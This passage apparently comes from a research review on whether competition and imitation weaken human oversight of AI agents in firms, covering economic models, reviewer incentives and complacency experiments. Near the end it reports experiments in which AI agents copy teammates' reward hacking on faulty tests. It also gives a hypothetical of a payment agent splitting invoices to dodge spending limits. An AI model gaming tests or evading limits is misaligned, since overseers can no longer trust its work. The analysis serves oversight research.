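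Suppose 100 firms let AI agents pay suppliers unsupervised and another 100 keep a human approver. In the first group, 50 firms earn a return of 24% and 50 lose 16%, for an average return of 4%. In the second group, 50 earn 6% and 50 earn 2%, which also averages 4%. Removing the approver does not change the average return, but the 50 firms that lost money close.

A consultant who arrives the next year finds 150 firms. Those that let their agents pay without approval earn 24% on average, the others earn 4%, and all of the 50 best performers are in the first group. The consultant could report these figures accurately and still have no basis for advising firms to drop the approver.

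In a Stanford University article on this research, Krakovsky (2004) describes how the idea came to Denrell at a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting after failures and winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly".

People hear less about failures even when there is a record of them, so missing firms are only part of the problem. *The Failure Gap* (2026), a blog post, describes a study of 2.4 million news articles, social media and online reviews that found failure under-reported in every domain it covered. In one example, the painkiller Advil failed to work 52% of the time, but people estimated 30%, and lowered that to 7% after seeing glowing reviews.

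*Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2020) models adoption by firms that see the results of earlier adopters as well as their choices. If firms saw every result, they would always abandon a losing project eventually. But in the model, successes are more visible than failures, and firms don't correct for this difference.

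Suppose a losing project succeeds for 40 adopters in 100, and a good one for 60. If observers hear about 90% of the losing project's successes and 45% of its failures, they count 36 successes and 27 failures, and conclude that the project is good. More adopters strengthen this mistake. With these success rates, observers tend to become more confident in the losing project whenever a success is more than 1.5 times as likely to be noticed as a failure. If the two kinds of project seem equally likely at first, and a success earns $1.20 for each dollar that a failure loses, the model's formula gives a 58% chance that firms never stop adopting the losing project.

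A careful observer could correct for this by treating silence as evidence. If a competitor announced an agent two years ago and hasn't mentioned it since, the agent may well have fallen short of expectations. Firms that reason this way should be less eager to adopt agents than firms that count only success stories.

This bias also gives us less reason to expect cascades to correct themselves. Public information can undo a wrong cascade if failures are as likely to be reported as successes. A steady supply of case studies from satisfied customers may instead prolong it.

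### Copying the agent without its controls

Together, these theories suggest a way that imitation could weaken oversight, though none of them is about oversight and this inference was not tested in the original work. Competitors can often see that a firm has adopted agents, but they can rarely see its spending limits, its approval queue or how often anyone reads the log. A firm that copies what it can see may therefore adopt agents without the controls that made them safe to use.

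Even adoption is hard to observe. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined 26,279 passages about AI in filings by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of such passages per 100 filings rose 6.3-fold, while the number describing AI in actual use rose 3.3-fold. The share describing actual use fell from about 26% to 13%. Karasan notes that the other passages weren't necessarily empty, since some describe risks or evaluations under way. Still, a manager who judged competitors' progress by how much they write about AI would overestimate it. To count as actual use, a passage had to identify the company, the technology and the application, and state that the system was in use, but it did not have to mention who checks the system's work.

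Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) argue that organisations adapt a practice as they implement it, depending on how well it fits them technically, culturally and politically. This is another reason to expect controls to go missing, since an approval step that slows down a powerful department is a poor political fit and would be easy to leave out.

Suppose a leading firm's agent saves $400,000 a year, and the firm spends $100,000 a year on controls that cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 0.5%. Its expected gain is $250,000 a year. A competitor correctly infers that the leader found adoption worthwhile, and buys the same agent without the controls. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year. The leader's decision was good evidence about using the agent with controls, but not about using it without them.

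In 19 years out of 20, however, the competitor has no disaster and comes out $100,000 ahead of the leader. Other firms, including the leader, may then see it as a success and copy it.

In that case oversight would weaken without any firm deciding to accept more risk. Followers would never have installed the missing controls, and researchers using a survey could easily mistake their absence for an effect of competitive pressure.

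Controls can also spread by imitation. A supplier may ship agents with spending limits switched on, and an auditor who has seen good practice at one client can recommend it to the next. This would be normative isomorphism strengthening oversight.

A proper test would need dated records of when and why each firm adopted agents and which controls it had at the start. If the inference is right, firms that adopted because a competitor did would have weaker controls than firms that relied on their own trials, when the task and potential harm are the same. The gap should shrink where controls are easy to see, for example among clients of one auditor or after a rule requiring firms to publish them. If followers' controls were as strong as the leaders' from the beginning, the inference would be wrong.

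Planting known errors and measuring how many get through would allow a fairer comparison than counting controls, because later adopters may have better agents that need fewer checks. The sample should also include firms that tried agents and gave them up, and tools that never caught on. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, found that studying only practices that were once popular biases estimates of what made them popular. A study of only today's agent adopters would have the same flaw.

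## Theory: how much checking a competing firm will pay for

A firm that copies a competitor's agent may leave out the controls by accident, but other firms know roughly what the controls would cost and decide how much checking to pay for. There are several recent economic models of that decision, and in most of them a firm checks too little because someone else bears part of the loss. A monopolist can check too little for the same reason.

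### The firm's own calculation

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows. The cost of verification, meaning checking whether the agent did what the firm intended, depends on people:

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until the result is clear / reviewer's experience

An experienced clerk can check an invoice in a minute, but it may take most of a decade to learn whether a ten-year supply contract was a good one, even if an agent drafted it for a few cents. Catalini and colleagues expect automation to get cheaper much faster than verification, so that more and more tasks will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

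Whether a check is too expensive depends on the firm's verification budget, B, which the firm chooses to minimise its verification spending plus the priced loss from unchecked work. That loss grows with the amount of work the agent does, the share nobody checks, how far the agent departs from what the firm wants, and the firm's priced liability.

Catalini and colleagues leave open how spending translates into checking, so a simple invented relationship is useful here. Let the unchecked share be e^(−B), let each unit of B cost c, and let K be the priced loss if nothing is checked. The firm minimises:

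c × B + K × e^(−B)

A little more checking costs c per unit and saves K × e^(−B) per unit. The firm stops where these are equal, at B = ln(K/c), which leaves a share of c/K unchecked. That share is 10% if K is ten times c and 50% if K is twice c. If K is c or less, even the first bit of checking costs at least as much as it saves, so the firm checks nothing.

Now let the total harm from checking nothing be 20c, and vary only how much of it the firm bears.

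| Firm's share of the harm | K | Work unchecked | Expected loss to the firm | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20c | 5% | c | 0 |
| Half | 10c | 10% | c | c |
| A tenth | 2c | 50% | c | 9c |
| A twentieth | c | 100% | c | 19c |

The firm's own expected loss is the same in every row, so an investor who looked only at the firm's losses from failures could not tell a careful firm from one that checks nothing.

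This calculation doesn't depend on the number of competitors. A monopolist with the same K and c would check just as much, so low liability costs are enough to produce weak controls even without competition.

Catalini and colleagues also find that a firm will spend more on verification as it deploys more agents, because it has more to lose. In the example, doubling the agent's work doubles K and halves the unchecked share. That is reasonable for a software check whose cost doesn't depend on the number of invoices. If people have to read each invoice, c doubles too, so the unchecked share stays the same and twice as many invoices go unchecked.

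A firm checks a better agent less. If a new version makes half as many errors, K might fall from 10c to 5c, and the firm would leave 20% unchecked instead of 10%. Its expected loss would still be c, because under this formula the firm uses the whole benefit to reduce its spending on checking. Checking has fallen only in step with the harm the agent could do, so oversight hasn't eroded. It would have eroded if the firm had overestimated how much the agent had improved.

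Cheap checking by a second AI can cause that kind of mistake. If an AI reviewer cut c to a tenth of its value, the firm in the 10c case would believe that only 1% of the work was unchecked. But if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent, the true figure is higher. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence.

### Losses that rivals share

Competition matters more when a firm's losses fall partly on its rivals. The clearest derivation of this effect, in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), is about lost consumer demand rather than lost oversight. The paper starts from the fact that dismissed workers are also customers.

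In their model, N identical firms each choose a share α of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Tasks get progressively harder to automate, so the next one also costs k × α to integrate. Each dismissal takes ℓ of spending out of the industry, but the firms share the market equally, so the firm responsible loses only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its own costs:

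s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could agree on the rate that maximised their joint profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and choose (s − ℓ)/k. Subtracting gives the amount of over-automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

With a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, a demand loss of 0.35 and k equal to 1, the joint optimum is to automate 35% of tasks. A monopolist also automates 35%, because it bears the whole loss of demand. The share rises to 61% with four competing firms and 70% with very many.

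The firms also hurt themselves. Compared with no automation, automating 35% of tasks raises each firm's average profit per task, across all its tasks, by about 6% of a wage. At 61% the gain is under 3%, and at 70% it is zero.

A firm in this model would automate the same share even if its competitors automated nothing. Competition increases adoption because competitors bear most of the damage a firm's automation causes, not because firms imitate each other or fear falling behind. This supports a version of the first claim that surveys would probably miss, because a manager could truthfully say that competitors did not influence the decision.

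The size of the effect is less convincing. The demand loss of ℓ = 0.35 assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products and recover 30% of lost wages elsewhere. These numbers fit an entire economy better than one industry. For most single industries, 2% of income seems closer to the truth, which would make ℓ 0.014 and the over-automation at most 1.4 percentage points.

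The same logic would apply to oversight if one firm's failure damaged a whole industry, for instance by making customers distrust every payment service that uses agents. Neither paper makes this calculation, but it can be done by combining them. Suppose a firm's unchecked work could cause the industry a loss of 20c, shared equally among its firms. A monopolist bears the whole loss and leaves 5% of its work unchecked. With four firms, each bears 5c and leaves 20% unchecked. With twenty, each bears c and checks nothing.

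Competition should weaken checks where customers blame the whole industry for a failure, because the careless firm then bears only part of the loss. It should strengthen checks where customers can tell which firm was at fault. They may leave that firm for a competitor, and its loss may then be larger than the industry's. A monopolist doesn't face this risk, because its customers have nowhere else to go.

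Catalini and colleagues also point out that one firm's checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use for free. The firm pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it checks too little. A monopolist would keep more of this benefit, but would still have little reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

### Paying people to check a reliable agent

So far c, the price of human checking, has been fixed, but Bastani and Cachon argued in 2025 that it rises as AI becomes more reliable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a firm may give up human oversight even when people and AI together would produce the best results.

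An employer usually can't see how hard a reviewer is working. Suppose the reviewer's pay depends instead on whether the final result is correct. If the agent is wrong with probability p, a reviewer who approves everything is still right with probability 1 − p, so careful work earns the reviewer more only when the agent has made a mistake. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

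For example, let a careful check take effort that the reviewer values at $1, and let it catch every mistake. A bonus for each correct invoice makes the effort worthwhile only if p times the bonus is at least $1. If an uncaught mistake costs the firm $500, the sums look like this:

| Agent's error rate | Loss a careful check prevents, per invoice | Smallest bonus per correct invoice that makes checking worthwhile |
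|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $10 |
| 1% | $5 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $1,000 |

At a 1% error rate, $1 of checking effort would prevent a $5 loss, but the firm would have to pay $100 in bonuses to get that effort. The bonus costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 4.5%, while checking is worth the effort down to an error rate of 0.2%. Between those rates, a firm that pays this way gives up checks that would prevent losses greater than the cost of the effort.

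The result depends on pay never falling below zero, which means the firm can't fine a careless reviewer. Personal liability, which GAO's certifying officers faced, is a much stronger incentive than losing a bonus.

More elaborate pay schemes may also help. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of any scheme based only on accuracy still grows without limit as the error rate p falls, but their general lower bound on that cost rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the bound triples for a risk-neutral reviewer, while the cost of the simple bonus rises a hundredfold. Nobody has shown that a scheme as cheap as the lower bound exists.

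Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If the firm plants errors in 5% of invoices and pays $20 for each one caught, careful checking earns a reviewer $1 per invoice on average, however reliable the agent is. Reid and colleagues listed planted errors as a way to measure attention, and here the firm also uses them to reward it. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Even then, if the agent's error rate is 0.1%, checking an invoice costs the firm $1 and saves it $0.50 on average, so a firm that counts only its own losses would stop checking.

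It also helps if people can predict where an agent will fail. If the 1% of invoices with errors all fall within a known 5% of the total, such as those in foreign currencies, the error rate in that group is 20%. A $5 bonus is then enough, and the average cost across all invoices falls from $100 to 25 cents per invoice.

These reviewers know the agent's error rate, whereas in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) workers can misjudge what an AI can do. A better system then improves the joint result only if workers still put their effort in the right places.

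Reviewers may also lose the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) restates a result that it calls the "reliability paradox", in which people maintain their skill by dealing with an AI's failures and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. The share of cases they must work on to stay competent is:

γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from failures, and γ is how quickly unused skill fades. If φ is 20 times γ, people must work on 33% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 83% when it fails 1% of the time. If checking a correct answer teaches a tenth as much as dealing with a failure, those shares fall to 21% and 31%. The paradox that a more reliable AI requires more human work remains, but it is much weaker.

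Even a monopolist has to motivate and train the same reviewers, but competition may affect how a firm responds. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm facing the paradox may limit or delay adoption, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A firm that delays adoption has more to lose when rivals can take its customers in the meantime. Competition could therefore push firms towards relying on AI alone, although Bastani and Cachon's argument does not itself establish that.

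### Risk that grows during quiet periods

Firms rarely know their agents' error rates as precisely as these calculations require. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who estimate the risk from recent experience and get it wrong. They hand part of their reasoning to AI and accumulate work that they could not reproduce, verify or correct themselves, which Meng calls cognitive debt. This debt does them little harm on ordinary days and a lot when the AI fails.

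After each period without a crisis, people lower their estimate of the risk by a fixed proportion. If they start at 30% and lower it by a tenth each time, they reach about 10% after ten quiet periods and under 4% after twenty. As the estimate falls, they rely on AI more, their debt grows relative to their skill, and the true risk rises until it exceeds their estimate.

Meng acknowledges that this depends on naive learning. A quiet period would not necessarily reassure people who understood that their growing reliance was raising the risk. Meng also assumes that AI gets worse as people rely on it more, which is hard to reconcile with its rapid improvement as its use has spread. That assumption works against the main result, though, because people use a worse AI less, so Meng has to assume that false reassurance has the stronger effect.

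After a crisis, people may repair the damage by using even more AI. This happens if they must meet an output target and have lost some of the skill to meet it without AI. Meng attributes the target to competition, but a monopolist's managers could set the same target.

Meng models competition explicitly as a penalty of size χ for producing less than average. Since everyone in the model ends up producing the same amount, nobody incurs the penalty, and the equations for individual choice are the same as if χ were zero. Greater competitive pressure therefore does not make people rely more on AI, though it raises the social cost of that reliance in Meng's calculation. This part of the paper gives little support to the claim that pressure weakens checking, even though the paper describes an arms race.

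### Prices that restrain agents

Competitive markets can also improve how agents behave. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents' objective combines their firm's profit and their score on the unauthorised task.

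When agents divert more capacity, employees have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers at the going wage. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and gives the agents a reason to return to it. Pinter calls this price discipline.

A shared risk weakens it. Diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output, but does not reduce the agents' scores. As disaster becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to an agent compared with the unauthorised task, so diversion increases further.

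The same economy can then settle into very different states. In Pinter's numerical illustration, agents may divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, although small changes in expectations would move the economy away from the middle state. The illustration is extreme, since a disaster destroys 99% of output and has roughly a one-in-seven chance of happening even in the best state. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates, which are informed guesses, produced a single state with fairly little diversion.

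In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive. If every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for employees and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which restores some of the incentive to divert. Verification also costs money, so more of it does not necessarily make people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make them better off, because it reduces the risk without sacrificing useful production.

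Price discipline works only on agents that care about profit. Pinter suggests an agent might care about profit because revenue pays for its computing, but an agent rewarded in training only for finishing tickets would not respond to wages. The model is therefore weak evidence that markets will make up for missing controls.

### What would remain under a monopoly

The models differ most in what a firm ignores or cannot see, and this determines whether a monopolist would behave any better.

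| Model | Assumption behind the result | With a single firm |
|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | The firm bears only part of the cost of failure | It checks just as little |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Rivals bear most of the lost demand | The over-automation disappears |
| Bastani and Cachon, and Yin and colleagues | The employer can't see effort and pays for accuracy | The cost of motivating reviewers is the same |
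| Meng | People judge risk by recent crises and ignore their effect on everyone else | False reassurance remains, and the penalty for lagging behind goes |
| Pinter | Each owner takes wages and the common risk as given | The owner would count its own part of the common loss, but not the workers' part |

Only Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive a distortion that grows steadily with the number of competitors, and it does not concern oversight. The third claim therefore needs a further assumption, such as that customers can't see how carefully a firm checks, or that failures damage a whole industry's reputation. If neither holds, low liability costs alone could explain weak controls in a competitive industry.

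### When checking wins business

Competition makes it hard for a firm to keep paying for checks that customers can't see. Catalini and colleagues expect a "lemons market", in which buyers won't pay more for verified work because they can't tell it from unverified work. A payment service that spends $15 per client on checking then has to match the price of a competitor that spends nothing, so it either cuts the checks or loses money. A monopolist could afford to keep the checks, but it has little reason to if customers can't see them.

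When checking costs some firms less than others, however, raising priced liability for failures can give those firms a competitive advantage. Suppose one firm pays c per unit of checking and another, with better records of past errors, pays half as much. If K is 10c, checking and remaining losses together cost the first firm 3.3c and the second 2.0c, so the second can charge less. If K is only half of c, neither firm checks anything, and the better records give the second firm no advantage.

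In a year without a failure, a firm that checks nothing earns more than one that checks carefully, but insurance can make careful checking pay off sooner. An insurer that can judge a firm's controls will charge a careless firm more every year, even before a failure.

Catalini and colleagues expect that, once failures cost companies money, those selling agents will compete on their ability to guarantee results. Guaranteeing results takes enough capital to pay for failures, and reliable records that make checking cheaper. Small firms may have neither. Catalini and colleagues think the best human reviewers could end up at a few large companies that guarantee their agents' work, while the rest of the market sells automation without a guarantee.

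## Experiments on overseers, imitation and competition

Most of the economic models make assumptions about how people behave, for example that reviewers check less carefully when an agent is usually right. Experimenters can test these assumptions by giving two similar groups the same work and changing only the machine that helps them. Psychologists have run such tests since the 1990s, many of them on flight simulators.

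### Watching a machine that is usually right

People tend to monitor a process less closely when a machine monitors it too, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while monitoring four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

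On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the other instruments contradicted all six. Even so, they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid.

These figures imply that the aid prevented about eleven errors per student and caused about six. That is a net benefit unless the average error it causes does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as the average error it prevents. An invoice agent could fail this test if it handles routine bills well but misreads large, unusual ones.

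The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Complacency therefore doesn't require the false reassurance in Meng's model, and a firm can't rule out complacency by asking reviewers whether they trust the agent.

Evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable for results makes them check automation more carefully. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association among students. These are correlations, though, and conscientious people may both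 feel more accountable and check more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students relied less blindly on an automated aid when they were made accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Imposing accountability may not have had this effect on the pilots because they already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them.

If that is right, naming an employee who must answer for an agent's payments would help most where nobody feels responsible yet. The firm should also be wary of the employee's account of what they checked, because the pilots tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared.

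None of these experiments involved competitors, so they don't test the third claim, that competitive pressure weakens controls. They do show that checking can decline without that pressure.

### Whether a better AI makes a worse reviewer

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied the question in office work rather than cockpits. He hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right.

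Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AI systems, assigned at random, and knew roughly how accurate their system was. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Score on a 10-point scale that includes confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
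| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can produce worse joint decisions because people stop making an effort. The table only partly supports this. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be chance (p is about 0.5), and the gap on the 10-point scale is borderline significant (p is about 0.05). Only the difference in time is clear, and it comes from recruiters with the weaker system working ten seconds longer, not from recruiters with the better system making less effort. Those with the better system took about as long as recruiters with no AI.

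Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the instructions also told one group that its system had performed "very well" and the other group that its system had performed "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the ten-point difference in accuracy. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time and effort.

Collins also compares the recruiters with the AI working alone. The better system was right 85% of the time on its own, while recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so their interventions did more harm than good. A firm that removed them would have less human checking but make better decisions. On this task, it would be replacing oversight rather than eroding it. The case would be different if a few of the AI's errors did far more harm than the rest, because average accuracy would not reveal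 them.

On the third claim, the experiment supports one step of Bastani and Cachon's argument, that effort depends on how reliable people think the AI is. It didn't vary the number of rivals or penalise slow work, and a manager with faster competitors might see ten extra seconds per application as a waste.

### Checking what an agent did

A recruiter sees one recommendation at a time, whereas someone checking an agent may have to follow dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People using the existing display, which lists the agent's steps and adds summaries, missed small errors that greatly affected the answer. A redesigned display reduced the time people spent finding errors.

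A better display lowers c, the cost of checking in the earlier model. However, reviewers who find errors faster don't necessarily find more of them, and a firm could use the time saved to give each reviewer more work.

One way competition could affect reviewers is through time pressure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people describe how they oversee AI. When time was short, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the result. They mention skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. One said that people who don't use AI tools "will be behind, because others are using AI tools".

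These accounts link rivalry to adoption and haste to weaker checking, but they are recollections, and nobody assigned the participants to different deadlines. Some of the reduced checking was reasonable, because some participants checked low-stakes outputs less carefully than important ones. But others noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention.

### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

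Complacency is a loss of attention, which a warning or a break may restore. A loss of skill would be harder to reverse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents causes both, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Bainbridge argued in a 1983 article on the "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite later studies that link AI use to fading skills, lower vigilance and less critical thinking. They also cite initial evidence that people writing essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. In other research they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions, or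 assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues infer that months of supervising agents would make people worse at supervising them. That is plausible, given what Bainbridge described, but it goes further than the cited results. Developers' shortcuts are direct evidence of how people check agents, but the developers may have been short of time and may still have the skill to look more closely. The essay writers were using AI to write, not overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity is at best an indirect measure of whether they could catch an error.

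They also propose a "potential" feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves an agent's work because its explanation reads well. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the next version on it. That version produces more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and the reviewer checks even less. Each step could happen without the others. A developer that trained on audited results, for instance, would break the loop even if reviewers were tired.

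Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. Both are reasons why adapting may be harder, but only measurements over time can show whether people manage it.

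A firm could make these measurements by randomly assigning some reviewers to do a share of the work without AI, having the others review agents full time, and planting the same known errors in both queues for a year. If both groups caught the same number of errors, the claim about lost skill would look weak. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of rotation and planted errors, along with removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Competition would be most likely to interfere with the last recommendation, since a firm under pressure to cut costs may be reluctant to give up those targets.

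### People following people

In the cascade model, people follow others even when their own information points the other way. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested this with 72 students in groups of six. The experimenters randomly chose one of two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark, the other two dark balls and one light. Each student in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess about which urn had been chosen, earning $2 if the guess was right.

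Cascades formed in about seven out of ten rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Some settled on the wrong answer because the first two students had happened to draw the less common colour. This supports the second claim in one respect, because it shows that people can converge on a mistake even when they have no desire to conform and are not competing with one another.

Later evidence suggests that people are less willing to follow others against their own information than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that the average person did so only when the odds that their own information was wrong were better than two to one. A person who weighed all the evidence equally would do so at anything better than even odds.

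The two findings are consistent. In Anderson and Holt's game, if the first two students guess according to their own draws and agree, a third student whose draw points the other way faces odds of exactly two to one that they are right. In the earlier example of firms whose trials are right 60% of the time, the odds that the first two firms were right were only about 1.14 to one, so the average participant in the third firm's position would have trusted their own trial.

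If every firm behaved like that participant, and later firms knew it, a cascade would begin only once one choice was three firms ahead of the other, instead of two. The share of cascades ending in the wrong choice would fall from 37% to about 23%. Reluctance to follow others would cost a firm money but give later firms more information.

Real decision-makers therefore seem less likely than the model suggests to adopt AI excessively only because they infer its value from other firms' choices. The urn game leaves out other reasons for copying, such as customers who expect a firm to use AI and the fear of being the only firm without it, so it can't show how strong those reasons are.

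### Agents following agents

AI agents can also copy one another, and much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests, and an honest agent could submit the correct program or report the faulty test.

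When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, though its size varied. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

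Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one cheat out of 172. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with the reviewer's rejection beside it, and 59 of 172 agents cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads both because agents take an acceptance as permission and because any cheat they see, accepted or not, shows them a method that works.

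Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early enough. One warning in the team chat brought cheating down to 20% when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted. Agents that had seen an acceptance were much harder to persuade than firms in a simple cascade, so their behavior looks more like copying for legitimacy than inference from others' choices.

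The cheating carried over only partly to later problems. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

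This is at most an analogy for the second claim, because an agent reading a record has no customers or budget of its own and does not weigh whether a technology is worth its cost. The experiments are more relevant to internal controls. Suppose one payment agent splits a large invoice to stay under its spending limit, and the payment goes through. Other agents that can read the payment history may start doing the same. If a reviewer rejects the next attempt but leaves it in the history, they may still learn the method from it. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

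### Rivalry, cheating and risk

Experiments on competition have mostly measured honesty and risk-taking, not oversight. Single studies disagree about the effect on honesty, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, asked many research teams to design their own tests of the same question, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of those designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of people would give in to a temptation without competition, an effect of this size means about four more in every hundred would give in with it. Results varied so much between designs that no single experiment is strong evidence either way.

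Competition can have a small effect on average but a larger one on people who are losing. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2010), in *Does Competition Enhance Performance or Cheating?*, had people solve computer mazes on which they could cheat, and paid them either for each maze or for beating the others in their group. Competition increased cheating among those who were bad at the task. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Rankings led professionals who were behind to take more risk, even when the rankings did not affect their pay. Students responded to rankings only when their pay depended on them.

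When only the winner gets a prize, a firm that trails by $10 million is certain to lose if it plays safe. A gamble that gains $15 million or loses $25 million with equal probability costs the firm $5 million on average, but gives it an even chance of finishing first. Dropping an approval step, by contrast, will probably bring a small gain but has a small chance of causing a large loss, so it suits a firm that is only slightly behind.

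For AI agents, these results suggest a narrower version of the third claim, in which competitive pressure may have little effect on controls at a typical firm but a larger effect at a firm that is falling behind. Comparing competitive and uncompetitive industries could miss this difference, because it would average struggling firms with comfortable ones. The size of any effect on oversight could be quite different from that in the experiments, because markets rarely give everything to one winner and a manager who removes a check may not see it as dishonest.

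### Testing competition and checking together

None of the experiments described here both varied competition and measured oversight. Skitka and Dell'Acqua measured how people used or checked a machine's advice, but the participants had no rivals. Huber and colleagues varied competition, but they studied morality, not how people check an agent's work. Combining the two sets of results requires assuming that people under competitive pressure treat a tedious check the way they treat a chance to cheat.

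The tasks are also unlike a firm's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI either measures performance on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Experiments usually end within hours, too soon to observe habituation over months or the loss of a skill. Participants nearly always act as reviewers, while the third claim is largely about the manager who decides how many reviewers to employ, how much time they get and whether their approval is needed at all.

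In a more direct test, some participants would run small firms, each dividing a budget between an agent's output and human checking. Reviewers would check invoices containing planted errors. Some firms would compete for customers on price and speed, and others would have no competitors. In each group, half the firms would pay for all the harm from missed errors and half would pay for a tenth of it.

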